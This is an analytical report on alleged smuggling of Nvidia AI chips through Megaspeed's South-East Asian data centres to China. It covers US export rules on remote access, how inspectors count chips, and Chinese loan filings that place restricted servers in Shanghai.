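The rental would have been lawful without a licence until November 2026, provided that nobody involved knew of a forbidden military or weapons use. Under the new rule, supplying a data centre's chips needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. Each H100 has roughly 15,800 TPP, so about 760 reach that limit and 1,000 exceed it. To confirm a lawful rental, an investigator would want to match the servers' serial numbers to the delivery records and see the machines running in Malaysia. The contract and the customer's ownership records would show who was renting, and usage logs would show how much computing the customer had and from what date. A contract without logs is weaker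 evidence, because a company could draw up the contract after the servers had left to explain where they went.

If a Chinese company's subsidiary owns the chips, the server room may look the same as in a lawful rental, so an inspector could find all 1,000 chips where the exporter said they would be and still miss the violation. The evidence is in company registers, shareholder agreements and board papers, and must show who the ultimate parent was, or where the real headquarters were, when the chips arrived. The arrival date matters because chips delivered before 17 November 2023 would have needed no licence.

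BIS would probably refuse a licence for that subsidiary. In January 2026, the government moved some exports to China to case-by-case review but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). On paper, an exporter therefore has a better chance of getting 1,000 H100s approved for Shanghai than for a Shanghai company's data centre in Malaysia, where US officials might find it easier to inspect the chips.

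Trucking the chips onward to China is the plainest form of diversion. The first sale may be lawful even if the onward shipment is not, and the original seller's liability depends on what it knew. Assembling the servers in Malaysia does not take them outside the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied the controls to certain foreign-made computing products destined for anywhere in the world, and the November 2026 rule keeps that scope while repealing most of the rest. Investigators need evidence from both ends of the route, because an empty rack in Malaysia shows only that the servers are gone, and a server in Shanghai with no earlier history doesn't show who sent it. Ideally, they would have the same serial number on a Malaysian delivery record and on a machine in China, with freight or customs papers linking the two.

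The shipment to Shanghai is lawful if a licence covers those chips, that recipient and that use. Under the January 2026 rule, the applicant must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A lawful shipment should therefore have extensive paperwork, and an investigator would compare the licence with the number of chips, the consignee and the date. Outsiders usually cannot make that comparison because BIS does not publish licences.

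### What Alibaba's subsidiary agreed with Megaspeed

Megaspeed's business looks most like lawful rental if its headquarters really were in Singapore and its servers stayed in South-East Asia. Internal records that Reuters reviewed also raise the question of how far its biggest known customer was paying for the servers themselves.

Those records contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. The total counts deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is not a measure of completed business. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services. (Washington blacklisted Apex along with Megaspeed in November 2026.)

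| Entry involving Apex | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly service agreements, late 2024 | $14 million to $16 million each | Computing services |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 computing modules |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 systems with Blackwell chips |
| Agreement, date not reported | $445 million | 2,248 computing modules |
| Indonesian project, date not reported | About $340 million | 625 systems |
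| Supplementary agreement | $1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops of computing, due by 28 February 2026 |

The monthly agreements look like ordinary rental, but the March 2025 deposits are harder to interpret. Both deposits relate to amendments of an agreement that runs until March 2028, and both come to about $3.45 million per module or system. A few months later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips at about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the associated components. At that price, a module is presumably a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

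Apex's deposits were about as large as the price of the hardware. Large cloud customers often pay in advance, and Megaspeed would eventually have had to return any refundable deposit. The records list one refund, of $50 million. Still, if Apex paid these sums, Alibaba was in effect financing the equipment. The deposits might explain some of the $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits" that the short seller Culper found in Megaspeed's accounts, although the amounts do not match.

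A customer can finance a provider's servers without owning them, so the licence requirement would depend on the contract. Apex has a Chinese parent, so nobody could supply it with these chips without a licence. If Megaspeed owned and controlled the racks and sold Apex only the use of them, the 2009 and 2014 opinions point towards a lawful rental. The case for a lawful rental is weaker if Apex could decide where the racks went or take them over when the agreement ended, because Megaspeed would then look more like a purchasing agent.

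BIS might go further and argue that racks ordered and paid for to meet Alibaba's needs were for Alibaba from the start. Its May 2026 guidance described the requirement as covering items "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, so the government may not accept that all such rentals were lawful. Nobody has published the contract terms that would decide the matter for Apex.

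Speedmatrix recorded a $547 million order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and Apex's $445 million agreement covers the same number of modules. The match suggests that Megaspeed bought the servers for Apex. If the rental was real, an inspector should be able to find all 2,248 in the data centres named in the contract, with logs of Apex's use. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the licences that the deals may have required.

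An Alibaba spokesperson said that the company would pursue every legal avenue and that the listing was a mistake. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips. The records do not contradict that claim. A customer that only logs in to someone else's servers never possesses the chips, so it has none to divert. But the denial covers Apex's own conduct and does not address what Megaspeed did with its servers or what Apex's deposits paid for.

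### The restrictions of November 2026

The idea for the remote-access rule predates the Nvidia scandal, though the scandal may well have hastened the rule. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the subject. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, nonetheless describes it as the first policy response to the scandal.

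The rule makes it harder for South-East Asian data centres to buy chips and to serve Chinese customers. The new licence requirement for the four South-East Asian countries applies even to operators with no Chinese customers, but it exempts American-owned companies, which gives them an advantage over local rivals in the same cities.

An operator anywhere in the world must also look into its customers' direct and indirect Chinese ownership. An operator that was already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review these applications case by case.

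Data centres that are networked to work as one count together, so an operator that splits a Chinese customer's work between two buildings may still exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also covers chips already delivered, so an operator needs a licence to switch them from local customers to large-scale Chinese use, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

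The Apex deals would be far above the threshold. The 44,820 petaflops in the supplementary agreement are about 60 times the threshold if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, and about 15 times if it refers to 4-bit operations. If the service exists, Megaspeed would need a licence to continue it after February, more than a year before the main agreement ends.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should help companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, which run such systems on a huge scale. It will also be difficult to police, because a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, and the company renting them out may not be able to tell.

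BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and tighter licensing. In early reactions, large data centre companies in Singapore played down the effect, and Equinix said its confidence in South-East Asia was unchanged, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). But Equinix is an American company that mainly rents out space and power, so its confidence is weak evidence about the prospects of a local neocloud that has borrowed to buy chips for Chinese tenants.

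Chinese developers have more to lose. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule would not cut off all of it, because it does not restrict smaller rentals and allows licences for larger ones. Moonshot's estimate is therefore better read as a worst case, and the actual effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

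### The arguments over closing remote access

The main argument for the rule is that a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Shanghai. Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced the House bill, said that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, Tang reports. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". BIS adds that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

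Moonshot, a leading developer, forecast that it would release major models half as often without rented computing, which is good evidence that rental mattered and that the controls on physical chip exports left a large gap. Lawful rental also gave smugglers a cover story. A small company in Singapore could order far more chips than local customers would use and truthfully say that Chinese firms wanted to rent them. A seller could not easily tell that order from one from a company that meant to ship the servers to China.

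The best argument against restricting rentals is that rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones. A server in Malaysia has a known owner who can cut off a customer, and US officials may be able to visit it with the host government's help. US officials have no such control over a server in Shanghai. If Chinese companies can no longer rent, some will pay more for smuggled hardware, and the restriction could increase the diversion it is meant to prevent. No figures yet show whether this is happening.

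Others will turn to Chinese chips. Alibaba expects its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028, and it is counting on its own chips to soften the effect of the remote-access limits. This somewhat supports the view that the controls strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors, though much of the shift would probably have happened anyway, because Alibaba was designing chips well before November 2026 and Beijing was already holding back H200 imports.

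The rule also has diplomatic drawbacks. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A rule written outside BIS can still be sound, but BIS will have to apply it, and the public had no chance to comment before it took effect. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to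 be among the main issues.

Enforcing the rule will require finding out who is actually using the machines. A Chinese developer could rent through a reseller in Singapore, and the data centre's operator might see only the reseller's account. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator is supposed to ask who the reseller's customers are. The operator then has to judge whether the reseller is what it claims to be, which Nvidia and Aivres found difficult with Megaspeed.

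## Inspecting a data centre and counting its chips

A company can produce a contract and a delivery note for servers that have since left the country. Someone has to visit the data centre to find out whether the chips are still there. US officials did this at Megaspeed in June 2025, and Nvidia says it has made several visits, but neither has published a count of the chips.

### How an end-use check works

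BIS can check a buyer before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. Megaspeed's suppliers could ship to Singapore and Malaysia without licences, so no application prompted a check beforehand. BIS could only check after delivery, which officials call a post-shipment verification.

Officials first choose a site, usually because a buyer's orders look odd in shipping data or because they received a tip. They then need a list of what the seller delivered, ideally with a serial number for every server and every chip inside it. In Megaspeed's case, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, a month before the visit. But most of the servers came from Aivres, the Californian assembler, which would normally hold the serial numbers of the finished machines. Nobody has said whether BIS also had Aivres's records.

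The host government has to agree to the visit, and it often sends its own officers along. The company can refuse, but refusing has consequences. Under a policy that BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, a warning to exporters that BIS could not confirm the company's good faith. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

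On site, inspectors compare the machines with the delivery list. They have to check for the chips inside each server as well as the label outside, because someone may have taken the chips out. On a working machine, an administrator can use a command to list the processors' serial numbers, but a machine that is switched off has to be opened. Inspectors also ask the managers who rents the computing power, who paid for the hardware and where the rest of it is. Ideally, they return some months later, at short notice, to check again.

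BIS has few people for this work. In recent years it has posted about a dozen export control officers abroad, though it can also send agents from the United States. Congress gave the bureau about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million, and that money also pays for licensing and rule-writing.

### The visit of 24 June 2025

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, BIS agents visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 for what the ministry calls a voluntary check, and Alice Huang was present. The agents interviewed her. Singapore's police also interviewed her that day for their own investigation and impounded her passport, because she did not live in Singapore and might leave.

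The ministry also says Singapore first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed through this check. Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024, and Singapore since February 2025. If the ministry is right, the two governments spent about four months investigating the same company without sharing information.

Neither government has published the findings. The joint statement from the Department of Justice and Commerce does not specify how many servers the agents saw or whether the serial numbers matched. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that the visit covered goods, documents and end-use compliance, but not what the agents concluded.

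The joint statement gives the location of the check only as "at Megaspeed". The company has its office in Singapore, but its known chip imports went to Malaysia and Indonesia. If the agents went only to the Singapore office, they could have read the paperwork and questioned Huang without seeing many chips.

There may have been other visits. In a letter of 11 November 2026 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons told the administration to preserve records of "inventory verifications" at facilities in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or elsewhere. Senators word such requests broadly, so this is weak evidence that US officials counted chips in all three countries. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed speaks of more than one inspection and says it cooperated.

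The Justice Department took over the lead after the visit, but that does not show that the agents found chips missing. The questions about Megaspeed's ownership and headquarters would have remained even if every server had been in place.

### What Nvidia counted

Jensen Huang was much more definite than either government. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," he said on 29 October 2026, in a Bloomberg interview carried by ChinaTechNews. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips being counted. He added that he thought the US government had done so too, but this was a guess.

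His claim covers only deployed chips, meaning those that someone has installed and put to use. The count would miss chips in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Megaspeed never mentioned, so Nvidia could have counted every deployed chip correctly and still not know where thousands of others were.

Bloomberg had reported a gap of this kind ten months earlier. Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centres, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Crypto News Navigator, which relayed the same investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from its launch in 2023 to November 2025, more than half of them Blackwell models. Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

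Some retellings go further than this evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, says Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. But Bloomberg compared the imports with the chips Nvidia saw, and Nvidia may not have seen them all. Some of the imports also went to Indonesia. Racks of Blackwell chips need liquid cooling and a lot of power, so a buyer may have to store them for months while a builder finishes the hall. That could reasonably explain a delay of a few months, but it would be a poor explanation if the chips were still in boxes a year later.

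Nvidia's description of the business is hard to reconcile with the import figures. According to CryptoRank, Nvidia told CNBC in October 2025 that it had visited several Megaspeed sites "yet again" that week and had found "a small commercial cloud". An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, 136,000 chips would need around 170 megawatts before cooling, and Blackwell chips use more. A cloud drawing that much power would be large, so either most of the chips were not yet running, they were somewhere else, or Nvidia was using "small" very loosely.

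Nvidia may have returned and found the rest of the chips before October 2026. If so, it could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many it saw, by model, site and date. It has a commercial interest in a reassuring conclusion, and so far it has given its conclusion without those counts.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its export compliance, according to CNA. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes the aim as accounting for all the restricted chips. The census will be most useful if the lawyers start from the suppliers' delivery lists. If they start from Megaspeed's own inventory, they could find every chip on it and still miss chips that the company had removed from the list.

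### Do the published totals fit together?

Newspapers and politicians have cited several very large figures in the case, and these measure different things. Warren and Coons, citing The New York Times, wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. That figure covers purchases and does not show that any of the chips went to China.

The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* puts the value of the chips at $7.5 billion or more, and its headline describes them as sold to China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, which summarizes that investigation, adds that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. It attributes the trade to a "labyrinth" of companies around Century Litong, the Shanghai server-rental firm, with connections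 to Megaspeed.

The largest number, $13.3 billion, is the value of Megaspeed's recorded contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls. The company's records do not show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

| Total | Relayed by | Period | Companies | Destination | Average per chip |
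|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $4.8 billion | Senate Banking Committee | June 2024 to November 2026 | Megaspeed | Not given | No chip count |
| At least $4.6 billion, 136,000 chips | Crypto News Navigator | 2023 to November 2025 | Megaspeed | Malaysia and Indonesia | $33,800 |
| At least $7.5 billion, 240,000 chips | The Information, Tom's Hardware | About three years from 2023 | Network around Century Litong, with ties to Megaspeed | China | $31,250 |
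| $13.3 billion in recorded contracts | AsiaOne | 2024 and 2025 | Megaspeed and its contract partners | None shown in China | No chip count |

The $4.8 billion and $4.6 billion figures probably describe mostly the same purchases, with different start and end dates.

The Information's two figures, $7.5 billion and 240,000 chips, are also consistent with each other. They imply a price of $31,250 a chip, or $250,000 for an eight-chip server. That is close to the price Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded for an order of 2,248 H200 servers, which was $547 million, or about $243,000 each. Some eight-chip servers are valued in Chinese loan records at up to $450,000, or $56,250 a chip, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Scarcity in China may account for some of the difference, and borrowers have an incentive to value their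 collateral generously. The Information's total therefore looks like what someone paid Nvidia's partners outside China, before any smuggler's mark-up. However, this is only weak evidence for the figures, since both come from one investigation and a reporter could have calculated one from the other.

They fit Megaspeed's imports much less well. Even if Megaspeed had sent all 136,000 of its known chips on to China, another 104,000 would have had to come from somewhere else. The mix of models differs too. More than half of Megaspeed's imports were Blackwell chips, which leaves fewer than 68,000 older ones. If most of the 240,000 were H100s and H200s, there were more than 120,000 of those, and at least 52,000 must have come from other buyers or from Megaspeed shipments missing from the customs data.

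The 240,000 chips therefore cannot all be the ones Nvidia failed to see in Megaspeed's data centres. If The Information is right, much of the hardware reached China by other routes, and a complete count at Megaspeed would not find it. Even if The Information is wrong, Megaspeed still has to account for its own imports. Megaspeed denies breaking the export rules, and Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion.

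### How many servers an inspector has to check

An inspector does not need to examine every machine. Suppose that a supplier delivered 1,250 eight-chip servers, 10,000 chips in all, and that 5 per cent of the servers have since disappeared. The inspector picks some at random from the delivery list and asks to see each one. The chance that all of them are there, so that the inspector misses the gap, is roughly

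chance of missing the gap = 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of servers checked. With 20 servers the inspector misses the gap about 36 per cent of the time. With 100 the figure falls to about 0.6 per cent, and 59 are enough to bring it below 5 per cent. (The true chances are slightly lower, because nobody checks the same server twice.)

Small gaps are harder to find. If only 1 per cent of the servers are missing, a check of 100 will miss the gap more than a third of the time.

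The alleged gap at Megaspeed would be about 15 per cent if 20,000 of its 136,000 chips were missing, and a random check of only 20 servers would miss a gap that size about 4 per cent of the time. A shortage of inspectors would therefore not explain a failure to notice it. More likely, the visitors lacked a full delivery list or did not see all of the sites.

The calculation depends on drawing the sample from the seller's list. If inspectors instead pick 100 machines from the racks, they will find all 100 present, because they cannot pick a missing machine. A tour on which the manager chooses the rooms has the same problem. Nvidia could have made this mistake even if it counted every chip it could see.

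A missing server may also be away for repair or in another of the company's buildings, rather than diverted. The inspector should ask where it is and go to see it, which gets difficult if it is in another country and the visit needs that government's consent.

### After the inspectors leave

A perfect count on 24 June 2025 would have established only where the chips were that day. It could not have covered the hardware that Megaspeed continued to import afterwards.

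A count also doesn't prevent anyone from moving the servers afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that some companies have removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection. The same article mentions an accusation that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, set up "ghost" data centres in South-East Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. Nvidia said at the time that it had seen nothing to support this. An operator with several sites could also move the same servers from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors, unless the inspectors recorded serial numbers or visited every site on the same day.

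Smugglers also do not have to empty a hall, because they can take one server at a time. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. It is not clear whether any of them came from a working data centre. But if one server were missing from a hall of 1,250, an inspector checking 100 at random would have only an 8 per cent chance of picking it.

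Repeated visits help, especially unannounced ones, as do records that build up between visits, such as electricity bills. A hall of 1,250 H100 servers under heavy load draws about 12 megawatts, so the bill should fall noticeably if a large share of them is removed. Removing one or two would not noticeably change the bill, and a drop could also mean that servers are idle. Automatic location checks, which Congress has taken up, would aim to cover the time between visits.

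### Singapore's investigation and its legal powers

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police, unlike the Americans, were investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. If they then went somewhere other than where the companies had declared in Singapore, the declarations may have been criminal.

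Singapore's authorities could not determine this on their own. In March 2025 K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said they did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (Fortune, 2025). Twenty months later, they still had not established who ended up with the chips that Megaspeed bought.

The ministry partly blames the American side. It says that Supermicro, a US server maker whose records the police wanted, gave only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials raised this with the US authorities on 7 July 2025, two weeks after the check at Megaspeed, and from September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying on 24 November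 2026, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." The US government may have been protecting its own criminal case, but it was asking Singapore to help with inspections while withholding records that Singapore needed to prosecute.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport on 26 February and she left the same day. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Singapore has had more success in other cases, charging four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences that include fraud over the purchase of servers. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

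Singapore controls some re-exports through its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which requires permits for listed military and dual-use goods, including some that only pass through the port, and for goods that a trader knows are meant for weapons of mass destruction. The list largely follows international agreements, so a server that only the United States restricts can generally leave Singapore without breaching the act. The police have therefore relied on laws against fraud and false declarations. A trader who sends such a server to China and declares it truthfully may break American law without committing an offence in Singapore.

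Most of the chips are not in Singapore. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but customers there used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to Tham. Lawrence Wong has offered to facilitate further American checks, and the two governments are working on a mechanism that would let the United States "do its own enforcement". This should make it easier to examine company files and interview managers in Singapore. But US officials will also need the consent of Malaysia and Indonesia to count Megaspeed's servers.

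Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said on 27 November 2026 that the government was also looking at how to strengthen its own regulations and monitoring against illegal trade, but had not settled on any measures, according to Lim (2026), in *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*. Gan thought the existing system for monitoring companies was already quite comprehensive and said Singapore lacked evidence from abroad, "because we can't do investigations in other countries". Stricter declarations would help prosecutors when a trader lies, but they would still need someone to look for the servers in Malaysia to prove the lie.

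## Finding Nvidia hardware in Chinese loan, lease and procurement records

US officials have no right to search a data centre in Shanghai, so anyone who wants to know whether missing servers went there has to rely on paperwork. In late 2026 reporters found filings in China's financial system in which lenders had listed AI servers as security for loans. The filings place restricted Nvidia hardware in China, some of it at a site linked to Alice Huang, but none of them shows that Megaspeed sent it there.

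### Why servers leave a paper trail

A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full Blackwell rack costs millions, so Chinese data-centre companies often borrow to get them. With a secured loan, the company owns the servers, but the bank can seize them if the company fails to repay. With a finance lease, a leasing company buys the servers, remains their legal owner and collects rent. A company can also raise cash by selling its existing servers to a leasing company and renting them back, while the servers stay where they are.

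In each case the lender has a claim on equipment in somebody else's building, so the borrower could sell it or pledge it again to another bank. Chinese lenders protect themselves by registering their claims in an online registry at the central bank's credit reference centre. A lender that fails to register may be unable to enforce its claim against a buyer who didn't know about it, or may rank behind a creditor who did register. Other lenders can search the registry by company name before they lend, and reporters can search it too.

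The lender writes the description of the equipment, and the registry does not verify it. Some lenders give a serial number, which ties the claim to a specific machine. Others give only a value, a location or total computing power. Filings therefore range from those that may leave little doubt about the chip to those that could describe almost any server.

Chinese law does not forbid a company to own a chip that it could not lawfully have imported under American rules, so a borrower can let a bank record the hardware as collateral. The bank mainly wants to know that it could resell the machine. Lenders may start to describe their collateral more vaguely, since they now know that reporters read the filings.

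A registered claim also does not prove that the equipment exists. Borrowers sometimes pledge goods they do not have, or pledge the same goods twice, as banks discovered in 2014 with metal stored at the Chinese port of Qingdao. The date on a filing is the date of the financing, which may be years after the servers reached China if a company sold them and rented them back.

### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

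Bloomberg published the most specific finding on 27 November 2026, in an article also carried by The Business Times. Shanghai Innovation Bank had lent 96 million yuan ($14 million) to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao, and its filings that month listed a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral. The rack was at Century Huatong's Yangtze River Delta Project.

An NVL72 is a cabinet about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and 36 Grace processors. It can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

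The filing included the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg's reporters looked up in a public warranty database. The database listed the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. It also listed a model name that matches Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72, according to bangkokbiznews's Thai account of the Bloomberg article (2026).

Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said on 30 November it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer and could not explain how the rack had reached Shanghai, where it said such equipment did not belong. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) adds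 that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample and said it had the required export licence, which it has not published.

Accounts differ on whether Gigabyte was talking about one rack or several. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) uses the plural. A single NVL72 contains 18 computing trays, which can have their own serial numbers, so the plural may not mean there was more than one rack.

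Gigabyte's answer makes the identification considerably stronger because it confirms that the serial number in the filing belongs to a real machine. Until then, the number could have been mistyped or invented. A borrower in Shanghai is unlikely to have known the serial number of a sample sent to Malaysia unless it had the rack, or at least the rack's papers. A photograph or an inspector's report would still be better evidence.

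If Gigabyte is right, the rack entered China between late 2025 and November 2026. Blackwell chips needed a US licence for China throughout that period, and no report has mentioned an approval. A licence to send the rack to Malaysia would not have covered its onward shipment to China. Unless the US secretly licensed that shipment, somebody broke the rules, although the filing does not show who.

The size of the loan is harder to explain. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded GB300 modules, presumably full racks, at $3.2 million to $3.8 million each, and Shuoyao borrowed about four times as much. The bank may also have relied on other equipment, a guarantee or Shuoyao's rental income. That is more likely than Chinese buyers paying a large enough premium for Blackwell racks to explain the loan, because banks usually lend less than their collateral is worth.

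A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent company in Tokyo. In late 2025 Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, and the documents described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

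The evidence for Kezhan's hardware is weaker than the evidence for the rack because it rests on Kezhan's own description, and no report mentions a serial-number match. The term "GB200 server" is also ambiguous and could mean a full rack of 72 chips or a single tray with four. The loan's value, about $13 million, is at least plausible. Thirty-two H200 servers would cost $7.8 million outside China at the roughly $243,000 each that Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded, or $14.4 million at $450,000 each, the highest value in the Chinese records.

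If the H200 entry is accurate and dates from the same loan, those servers are hard to explain as a legal purchase. Kezhan's loan came about nine months before licensed H200s began to arrive in China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that those shipments began in August 2026.

### What connects the site to Huang and Megaspeed

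Alice Huang's husband and sister had interests in companies connected with the Yangtze River Delta Project, and Shuoyao has a more direct tie to Megaspeed. Shuoyao had not answered the questions Bloomberg sent it over the past year, but in November 2026 it issued a rare public statement confirming that it was one of Megaspeed's service providers. It described the relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", in the translation Stan quotes.

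That statement leaves the smuggling allegation largely unresolved. A service provider supplies its customer, whereas the alleged smuggling would require hardware to go the other way, from Megaspeed or its suppliers to Shuoyao. But the two companies evidently knew each other, and Bloomberg reports that they overlap substantially. An investigator would want to know what Megaspeed was paying Shuoyao for.

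According to bangkokbiznews, Megaspeed showed investors an artist's impression of the Yangtze River Delta Project in 2024 and presented it as its own largest data centre, without naming the country. If the picture was accurate, Megaspeed's biggest site was in Shanghai, even though it bought chips as a South-East Asian operator. But it may have used the image to represent a building that did not exist yet, as start-ups do. The picture is better evidence of a connection between Megaspeed and the site than of any chips there.

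Local media also say that the complex's designers planned for as many as 800,000 servers. Two tenants there could have no connection to each other, so Kezhan's presence does not tie it to Huang. According to Voltgrid News, Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed sent any Nvidia hardware to the complex. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### The leases that Reuters found

Two days before Bloomberg's article, Reuters reported on a larger group of filings in the central bank's registry. They cover up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, and $31 million of networking equipment. The filings do not establish that the servers contained chips barred from China, or how and when the equipment got there, according to the Reuters report, which The Korea Times carried.

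Most of the servers appear in filings about Century Litong, the server-rental firm. Between May and December 2024, it took out five leases on up to 512 servers, valued in the records at 1.42 billion yuan (about $200 million). Four of the leases list the equipment's location as the Yangtze River Delta complex, where Century Litong's parent had disclosed a server-rental business in 2023.

In one transaction, a unit of AVIC financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to Century Litong. AVIC is a Chinese state aerospace and defence group that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. Under a finance lease, the AVIC unit would have been the servers' legal owner. The financing does not show that AVIC used the servers, and Chinese state groups run leasing businesses that finance many kinds of equipment. A US official reviewing a licence application would still have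 wanted to know about the financing.

The remaining 252 machines appear in the filings of Wuhu Century Longteng, a company that Huang's sister controlled until early 2026. In April 2026, the company pledged them to Ping An Bank to secure a $70 million loan. They are listed as AI computing modules, with no location given. The company developed a data centre in Wuhu, about 300 kilometres inland from Shanghai, but the modules could be somewhere else.

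The loan comes to about $278,000 a module, which is close to the price of an eight-chip Hopper server and far below the price of a Blackwell rack, so "module" probably means a single server here. In Megaspeed's records, the word sometimes means a rack worth more than ten times as much. Adding up modules from different Chinese and Singaporean documents therefore risks counting quite different machines as equals.

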